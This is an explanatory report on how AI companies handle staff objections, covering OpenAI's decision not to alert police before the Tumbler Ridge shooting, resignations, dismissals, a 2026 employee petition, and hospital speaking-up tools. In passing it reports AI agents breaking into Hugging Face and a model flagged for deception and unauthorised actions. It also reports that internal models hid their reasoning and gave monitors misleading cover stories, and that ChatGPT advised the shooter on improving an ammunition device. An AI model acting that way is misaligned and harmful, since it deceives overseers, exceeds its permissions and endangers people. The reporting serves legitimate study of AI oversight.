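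Those launches might also have made it easier to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers who couldn't have GPT-6.1 still had a very recent model to use. In April 2025 the company also had an acceptable model to fall back on, but HH seemed likely to attract more daily users, which product staff wanted.

Professional jurisdiction may also have mattered. In 2025 the doubts came from the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, so colleagues would naturally have heard them as a complaint about tone, which a product manager might feel entitled to weigh against growth. In 2026 the findings concerned deception and unauthorised actions, which are safety staff's work, so a colleague in product could hardly say that Jain's team was straying outside its field.

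All of these explanations predict both outcomes, so two cases can't distinguish between them. The sample is also biased, because the public usually hears about an objection after a disaster or a dramatic cancellation. Cases where testers' doubts quietly delayed a model, or where OpenAI overruled doubts that turned out to be unfounded, would be much harder to find.

OpenAI's promise about qualitative signals was meant for cases where a model scores well and is popular in its user trial, and only the testers are uneasy about it. Such a case would be more informative than GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not test the promise because its scores were bad.

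## Who decided whether OpenAI should warn the police about a user?

In June 2025, about two months after OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, some of its staff had to decide what to do about a user who seemed dangerous. Their evidence was one person's conversations, so test scores and A/B tests couldn't help them. Eight months later that person killed eight people. OpenAI and the people suing it still disagree about who decided not to call the police.

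### From the flag to the shooting

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system flagged it several times that June, according to a memo to Canadian ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). About a dozen employees then reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal first reported this debate, and The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) retells it. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

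O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at the local secondary school, and then herself. A violent user who has been banned can return by opening another account, and unless someone connects the two, the new account carries no record of the earlier violations.

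In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Altman did not mention that any employees had wanted to make a report.

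### Two accounts of the decision

Summaries of the Journal's reporting differ on who made the decision. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the dozen employees debated the matter and decided against contacting the police. According to The Next Web, the company's leaders overruled those who wanted to do so. The first would be a disagreement among colleagues, while the second would be an override if the leaders understood the concern.

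On 2 September 2026, thirty people who had been at the school sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. Bond (2026) describes their new allegations in an NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane leads the global affairs team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't know it first-hand.

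Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

| Point | Plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged and reviewed the account in June 2025 | Agreed | Agreed |
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | Agreed | Agreed |
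| The conversations justified a report at the time | Alleged | Says they did not meet its threshold |
| Global affairs overruled the investigators | Alleged | Denies that Lehane was involved or that political or public relations factors played a part |
| Altman ratified the decision | Alleged | Disputes the plaintiffs' account of its decision-making in general |

The investigators' advice to call the police is harder to place in the table because the plaintiffs allege it, the Journal reported that some employees gave it, and OpenAI has mostly discussed the threshold in public instead.

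Kwon's denial about Lehane is firm, but a reporting line shows who manages the investigators, and that person may not be the one who decides a case. In the statement NPR published, Kwon did not name who made this decision. Kwon said the investigators and lawyers define the referral standards and apply them to difficult cases, which might mean they made the decision themselves.

The plaintiffs' accounts also differ slightly. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the suit alleges, based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Lehane could be one of those leaders, so the two versions may be compatible. But the victims' lawyers have a reason to prefer a story in which the company put its image first, OpenAI has a reason to deny it, and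 no court has yet tested either account.

### Three professions with a claim to decide

Whoever made the decision, at least three professions could have claimed jurisdiction over it.

The investigators had the best claim to judge how dangerous the user was. Such cases were their job, and they had read the conversations.

Lawyers had a claim to a say in the decision because a report to the police discloses what a user wrote in private. The law on such disclosures is unsettled. In later court arguments over whether to keep the chat logs secret, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling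 on court records, not on warnings to the police, but a lawyer in June 2025 could reasonably have doubted whether the law allowed a warning. No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the threat.

Public affairs staff had the weakest claim, though they might have known which police force to call and how it would react. They deal with governments and have to defend the company's policy if something goes wrong. When Canadian ministers demanded an explanation after the shooting, OpenAI sent its head of policy and six other representatives, and O'Leary wrote the letter that followed. But public affairs staff also have to consider how a report to the police would look in the newspapers, which has no bearing on whether a teenager is about to shoot someone. Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, accuses Lehane of putting this consideration first. If anyone at OpenAI did think that way, they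 misjudged even the publicity, because reporting a harmless user would have embarrassed the company far less than failing to report this one.

Which profession should decide depends partly on what people think the problem is. Staff who enforce OpenAI's rules can solve a breach of those rules with a ban, but a ban does very little about a possible attack, so in that case the investigators' opinion should carry the most weight. OpenAI's reviewers considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether the user might attack someone, but the company acted only on the rule breach.

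According to Kwon, the investigators and the lawyers have the same boss, so at least one person can weigh danger against privacy. That person may still have to judge a threat that others understand better, as the chief executive did in Bristol. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". Marple left before this case and now co-directs a non-profit that works on AI risks, so his comment is an informed opinion about the arrangement but not evidence about this decision.

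### What the threshold asked of the investigators

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). An experienced investigator can form a view from the conversations on whether the risk is credible, meaning that the person intends the harm. But it is often impossible to tell whether the harm is imminent unless the user mentions a date.

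O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the earlier criteria depended heavily on those details. If so, an investigator could be convinced that a user was dangerous and still have to concede that the case did not meet the criteria, because the user had never named a school or a day.

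In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so it wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly and still got a terrible result. Requiring imminence makes good sense if the police would respond by breaking down a door that night, but much less if a local officer would visit the family and ask about guns.

The reviewers may have believed that the case met OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. According to The Next Web, those who wanted to call saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the company's own wording. An OpenAI spokesperson later referred to a "higher threshold". The two sides may therefore have agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether these conversations met it. If so, the outcome depended on who had the final say. Hospital calling criteria require a nurse to summon help once a patient's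 score is high enough, whereas someone at OpenAI seems to have used the threshold as a reason not to call.

### The case for restraint

Soon after the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) against expecting OpenAI to report every alarming conversation. He warned that lower thresholds for reporting would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would expose some users to undeserved police investigations. A duty to report would presumably also extend to companies that carry emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. Geist thought OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. That is a fair standard, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing the process, so he wanted companies to publish their criteria and yearly figures for their reports.

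Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far the law should compel private companies "to work on behalf of the state". Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of private conversations without users' consent. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for doing too little about what it read. People with violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, even though some of them would have been better off talking.

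The strongest reason for restraint is arithmetic. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly report innocent people. In this invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack:

1. An automated system flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else. That makes 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent users.
2. Human reviewers refer 90% of the flagged planners to the police, and mistakenly refer 1% of the flagged innocent users.
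3. The police receive 405 correct reports and about 5,000 wrongful ones. Roughly twelve out of thirteen reports are wrong.

If the company then loosens its criteria, so that reviewers refer 96% of the planners but also 3% of the innocent users, the police receive 432 correct reports and 15,000 wrongful ones. That is 27 more correct reports and 10,000 more wrongful ones, or about 370 wrongful reports for each extra planner. The change might be justified if the police respond to a report with a quiet phone call, but probably not if they send armed officers to a frightened teenager's house.

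The real number of alarming conversations is also large. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI has given no similar figure for violence against others.

The same arithmetic is a weaker argument against reporting Van Rootselaar. In the example, the chance that a user is planning an attack is one in a million at first, but about one in 1,100 after the automated flag and one in 13 after human review. Software had also flagged her account, and some of the people who then read it closely were worried enough to want the police involved. A low base rate is a good reason not to let software call the police by itself, but a much weaker one for dismissing the concerns of experienced reviewers.

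Some "wrongful" reports would also do some good. When nurses at the Mayo Clinic worried about a patient, the patient usually needed attention but seldom needed intensive care. Similarly, a teenager who keeps imagining a shooting may need help even if she would never carry one out, although the police may not be the best people to give it.

Owen and Hayes wanted the Canadian government to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law, and Eby called for a national threshold for reporting to the police. A common threshold would make companies more consistent, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular conversation met it.

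### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and had brought in experts in mental health and behaviour to help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

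According to the letter, OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", before the shooting. If it had reviewed its banned accounts then, it might have reported Van Rootselaar in time, though O'Leary did not say exactly when the looser criteria took effect. Solomon later asked OpenAI to re-examine old cases. Altman told him this was already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Nobody knows whether the RCMP would have acted on a report or could have prevented the attack.

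These changes make a referral easier to justify, but OpenAI has not said that investigators can now make one without an executive's approval. According to its April account of the process, trained reviewers assess flagged conversations, and serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI then writes that "we notify law enforcement" but does not specify who makes the final decision. OpenAI made the changes voluntarily and could reverse them.

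OpenAI has since added responses between a ban and a call to the police. In July 2026 it began telling parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. It also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no outcomes and no figure for any earlier quarter. The number therefore can't show whether OpenAI now reports more people, or how many of the reports were mistaken. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, with "relevant data", in early 2027, which may provide some of what Geist asked for.

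Police requests can't replace warnings from OpenAI, because the police have little reason to ask about a user they have never heard of. Governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

### The lawsuits so far

By September 2026 the victims and witnesses had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the newest claims, saying it had walked away from mediation. British Columbia and the local school board then filed their own suit, with eight claims under California law. The suit centres on a duty to warn the police. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied this duty to an AI company.

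OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. That argument does not address who made the decision in June 2025. In October the company also went to court in British Columbia to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooting, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported.

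On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Mother Jones, an American magazine, had already published parts of them. Its November article, which relies on unnamed sources, says ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute" and later advised her how to improve it. The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were when OpenAI's staff read them. The plaintiffs will need the company's internal messages or testimony from the people involved to find out who overruled whom, if anyone did.

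## What happens when staff take a concern outside the company?

Some OpenAI employees had wanted to call the police, but the public learned this only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when people talked to the Wall Street Journal. Employees who think their warnings aren't being acted on can go to the press much sooner. They can also resign and explain why, sign a public letter, or take what they know to an outside evaluator or a regulator. Stephen Bolsin similarly took his doubts about heart surgery in Bristol to the Department of Health.

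Taking a concern outside the company changes the trade-off that the Swiss cancer staff described. Speaking up may be more likely to achieve something, because customers, legislators and journalists can put pressure on a company in ways its own testers can't. But it is also riskier, since it can end a career or break a confidentiality agreement.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

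Within days, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back any such shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

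The link between publicity and change is unusually clear here, because OpenAI gave up the terms within about a week of the report. Later employees then had much less to lose by resigning and speaking out, but the change did nothing to address Leike's original complaint, since the team and its computing power were gone.

### A petition the employers supported

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at several leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan reported its launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.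 They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the signatories' request. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to agree to than slowing down now.

The list of signatories suggests that concern extends beyond safety staff. It includes Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the petition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against its approach on the same day, although his chief scientist had signed it.

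Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who signed were therefore agreeing with their boss. That makes the number of signatures a poor measure of dissent, but the petition may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If each company believes the others will never slow down, it helps to learn that the others' chief scientists want to be able to.

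There is less evidence that the petition changed what governments did. Two months later, leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This promise by companies to regulate themselves falls well short of what the signatories requested. The pledge also followed a summer of hacking by AI agents, which would have put pressure on the companies even without the petition.

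### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, so he was one of the capabilities staff. He wrote that he had spent three years doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He also said he was leaving the industry.

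Coxon was more generous to his former employers than these lines suggest. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes well but felt it had to get there first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

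Coxon's complaint is about the fifth of the six steps, where someone decides. By his account, the people in charge had noticed the danger, understood it and carried on. He also wrote that executives expressed fear in private but spoke more calmly to the press. It isn't clear whether he raised his concerns inside Anthropic before he left. But if he was right about the executives, another internal warning would have added little to what they already believed.

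He had less evidence about Anthropic than "three years" implies. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, cites a report that he joined the company only in July 2026. He also left before his first Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of acting for money but doesn't show that he was right.

Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that his own personal estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to paddo, two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account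 "broadly accurate". These three may not represent the staff as a whole, but an employer can't easily dismiss a former employee as ignorant when its own head of alignment science agrees with him.

Amodei didn't try. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN on 13 September.

Coxon is only one person, but he and the research chiefs who signed the petition are good evidence that people who make models more powerful can be as worried as those who test them. People so readily assume that objectors come from safety teams that ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a "former safety researcher". His actual job may have made him more persuasive, since nobody could accuse him of exaggerating the importance of his own department.

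Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo. Posts about earlier resignations had far fewer, with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. paddo credits the post's reach to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon wrote. That probably helped, but the Wall Street Journal had also published an interview with him minutes before his thread, and the public had spent the summer reading about AI agents that broke into real companies.

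Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay that called for a slower pace of development, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators would get lasting access to Anthropic's safety practices. Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would expand outside access too. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone of Anthropic's actions, but the company was already moving in this direction. Amodei had signed the petition in July, and Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, writes that he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: AI was starting to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

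The two men also wanted different things. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). So Coxon won a lot of agreement and may have helped evaluators gain access, but development did not visibly slow.

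### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI employees also spoke out in the days after Coxon resigned. Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Jasmine Wang warned about rushing towards AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI fired all three about three weeks later. In a statement on 1 October, the company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*,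 2026).

Two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently. A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* gives the researchers' version of events, and each of them added details on X. OpenAI has not confirmed the reasons they give for each dismissal.

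| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents first |
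| Wang, who co-led a programme on the case for a model's safety | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also shared an internal memo with the reporter of NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), in which a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

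OpenAI has not published what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Its position on METR is also unclear. The Straits Times reported that the violations included work with an outside evaluator. A week later, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

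The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but speaking out can't be the whole explanation. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and Pachocki, who called publicly for "extreme caution" after Coxon's resignation, is still described as the company's chief scientist. A company investigating a serious hack also has good reason to guard the details. OpenAI may have found real breaches, or it may have used minor ones to remove people it found troublesome. It may also have enforced rules it had never made clear, which would fit the researchers' statement that the policies "were being developed in real time".

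The best way to tell these apart would be to check whether an OpenAI employee who handled information in the same way but never criticised the company kept their job. Outsiders can't do this, and OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish personnel files.

Colleagues can become more careful without knowing the true reason. The three researchers wrote that people still at OpenAI had become afraid to speak. The researchers are hardly neutral, and nobody has published a measurement of this fear, but any of the three explanations could produce it. Employees who can't tell what they're allowed to say will probably avoid even some things that are allowed. People in Korbak's position are especially exposed because a go-between has to pass information across a boundary that other colleagues are paid to defend.

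The researchers urged OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Clear rules would be worth having whichever side is right about the dismissals.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal records and published a report in late August that gave details of the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour. The investigators called their work "brief" and depended on OpenAI for access, whereas a regulator can compel a company to hand over documents. The Straits Times cites a report that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it isn't known whether any employee prompted it.

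### Anonymous sources

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, told her that researchers had found these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

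Mills's sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to stop training new models, and some favoured keeping the best models inside the companies. The last proposal has a weakness, because unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared they would put profit first. Coxon, by contrast, thought executives understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Employees who think their bosses don't understand the risks should bring them better evidence. Those who agree with Coxon need a way to change their bosses' incentives, such as a law that applies to every competitor.

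Anonymity protects the sources, but it makes their warning harder to assess. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, some may not work at either company, and "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. Mills doesn't break the sources down by profession, so her readers can't tell whether product managers share the researchers' doubts. Still, outsiders can't test a model they don't have, so leaks may be their only early information.

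The report had no obvious effect on either company in the following days. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Both had taken these steps before the article appeared.

### Who is left to object

A resignation can draw attention to a problem and also remove one of the few people inside who would have kept raising it. The economist Albert Hirschman described this trade-off in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), arguing that the members who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses their criticism.

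Suppose that five of a company's twenty testers would object to a risky launch, and three of those five resign. If their replacements resemble the original team, about one in four of them will be willing to object, so the company will have on average 2.75 objectors instead of five. The loss could be larger in practice, because new testers don't yet know whom to call, and cautious people may not apply to a company that others have just left in protest.

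Departures don't always weaken the people who stay. Coxon's departure led Hubinger and others to say in public what they might otherwise have said only to each other. Some objectors also keep working elsewhere in the industry. Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic and signed the July petition. His move kept his expertise in the field, though OpenAI lost it.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. Neither company has published figures on how many departing staff had first raised a safety concern, or whether their colleagues raised fewer concerns afterwards.

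In October OpenAI lost two of the people who had investigated its most serious known incident, including Korbak, METR's main technical contact. Korbak's replacement will have to decide how much to tell METR, knowing what happened to Korbak.

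## Do training, scripts and checklists get concerns raised and acted on?

Most organisations would rather deal with a safety concern before anyone resigns or talks to a journalist about it. Hospitals have tried to make speaking up internally more effective with courses, scripts for difficult conversations, and checklists that require everyone in an operating theatre to talk before the surgeon cuts. These tools are fairly cheap and leave the hierarchy mostly unchanged, which probably makes them easier for senior doctors to accept but may also limit what the tools can achieve.

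### Scripts for passing on a concern

The best-known script is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might report that a patient's breathing rate has risen from 16 to 28 breaths a minute over the past hour (situation) and that he had bowel surgery two days ago (background). She would then say she suspects a serious infection (assessment) and wants the doctor to come within ten minutes (recommendation).

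The last two parts of SBAR are the hard ones for a nurse because, in Andrew Abbott's terms, they are diagnosis and treatment, which doctors usually regard as their own work. A script that requires them gives her a reason to say what she might otherwise only hint at. The tester in the invented case could use SBAR too. After describing the missing logs, she would write that the agent might be hiding its failures and that the release should wait until someone had run 400 more sessions. A product manager would find it harder to classify that as a minor bug. But SBAR helps mainly at the fourth of the six steps, where someone with power hears the concern, and it can't prevent an override.

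McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, reviewed ten years of research on handoffs, where one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another on the same unit. They rated the evidence that SBAR makes patients safer as low-certainty. Much of it comes from an earlier review of 11 studies, most with a before-and-after design. Five of the 11 found a significant improvement. Only four looked at nurses phoning doctors about a change in a patient, the use closest to a warning between professions.

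It is also hard to get people to use the script. In another review that McCarthy and colleagues discuss, staff followed SBAR much more closely after training in classrooms, but only slightly or moderately more closely on real wards. Ten studies in that review measured patient outcomes, but none of them checked whether staff had used the script properly or communicated more clearly. If one of these studies finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether SBAR failed or staff never really used it. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison of two American nursing homes, one with standard SBAR and one with a customised version. Staff used the standard form for 43% of the communications they reported and the customised one for under 9%, and they saw the script as "an expectation of management". The two homes sent similar shares of residents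 to hospital.

A German trial randomised when doctors in seven intensive care wards used an SBAR-style checklist on a tablet at shift changes. At other times they used an unrelated checklist on the same tablet, so that they would feel equally observed. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly. These outcomes depend on many other things, so a somewhat better handoff could easily leave them unchanged. By contrast, 95% of nurses in a Norwegian survey cited in *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication* said that a version of SBAR had improved treatment and safety.

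I-PASS, a longer script that doctors mostly use with other doctors, has better evidence. The outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then sums this up, which shows whether they understood it. According to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality report behind McCarthy and colleagues' article, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after nine training programmes for children's doctors adopted I-PASS. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Three of the nine sites had no significant reduction in errors, and one had more errors than before.

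The reviewers raised their rating of this evidence from low to moderate certainty, partly because the idea makes sense and similar methods had worked in air travel. That reasoning is fair, but it adds no data about patients. Almost all the favourable results come from the team that developed I-PASS, which tested it together with workshops, role play, feedback from observers and a campaign to change the culture. The only two randomised trials found no significant effect on patients, though they too measured outcomes that a handoff might not affect much. I-PASS probably does stop some information from getting lost between shifts. But the incoming doctor wants to know about the patient, so these studies provide little evidence about giving a warning to someone who would prefer not to hear it.

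### Saying it twice

AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* requires a team member whose concern gets no response to voice it firmly at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they must go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. Anyone who discovers an essential safety breach should also feel able to "stop the line", which halts work at once until the team has resolved the problem.

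The two-challenge rule comes from aviation, where it is stronger. Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, traces it to an army aviation manual that lets a crew member take over another person's critical duties if that person doesn't respond to two challenges. A nurse can't take over an operation, although she may be able to halt it, so in a hospital the rule mostly gives her a second attempt to raise the concern and someone else to call.

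Even this weaker version could help because, like a high early warning score, it gives a nurse licence to go over a doctor's head. But the doctor has to recognise the first two attempts as challenges, and in the simulated emergencies in Ontario, senior obstetricians often didn't. The rule also depends on having someone more senior who answers the phone and might disagree with the doctor.

Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart taught the rule to trainee anaesthetists and found that they spoke up more to other doctors in simulated obstetric cases. The researchers observed the trainees' behaviour, but they compared the same trainees before and after a lesson on challenging doctors, so the trainees could have guessed what the second simulation was testing.

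### A workshop that made no measurable difference

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a stricter test with 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions, all taking a compulsory course on managing crises. They randomly assigned 35 to attend a 50-minute speaking-up workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to attend it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each created a problem that called for a challenge. From videos, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three events.

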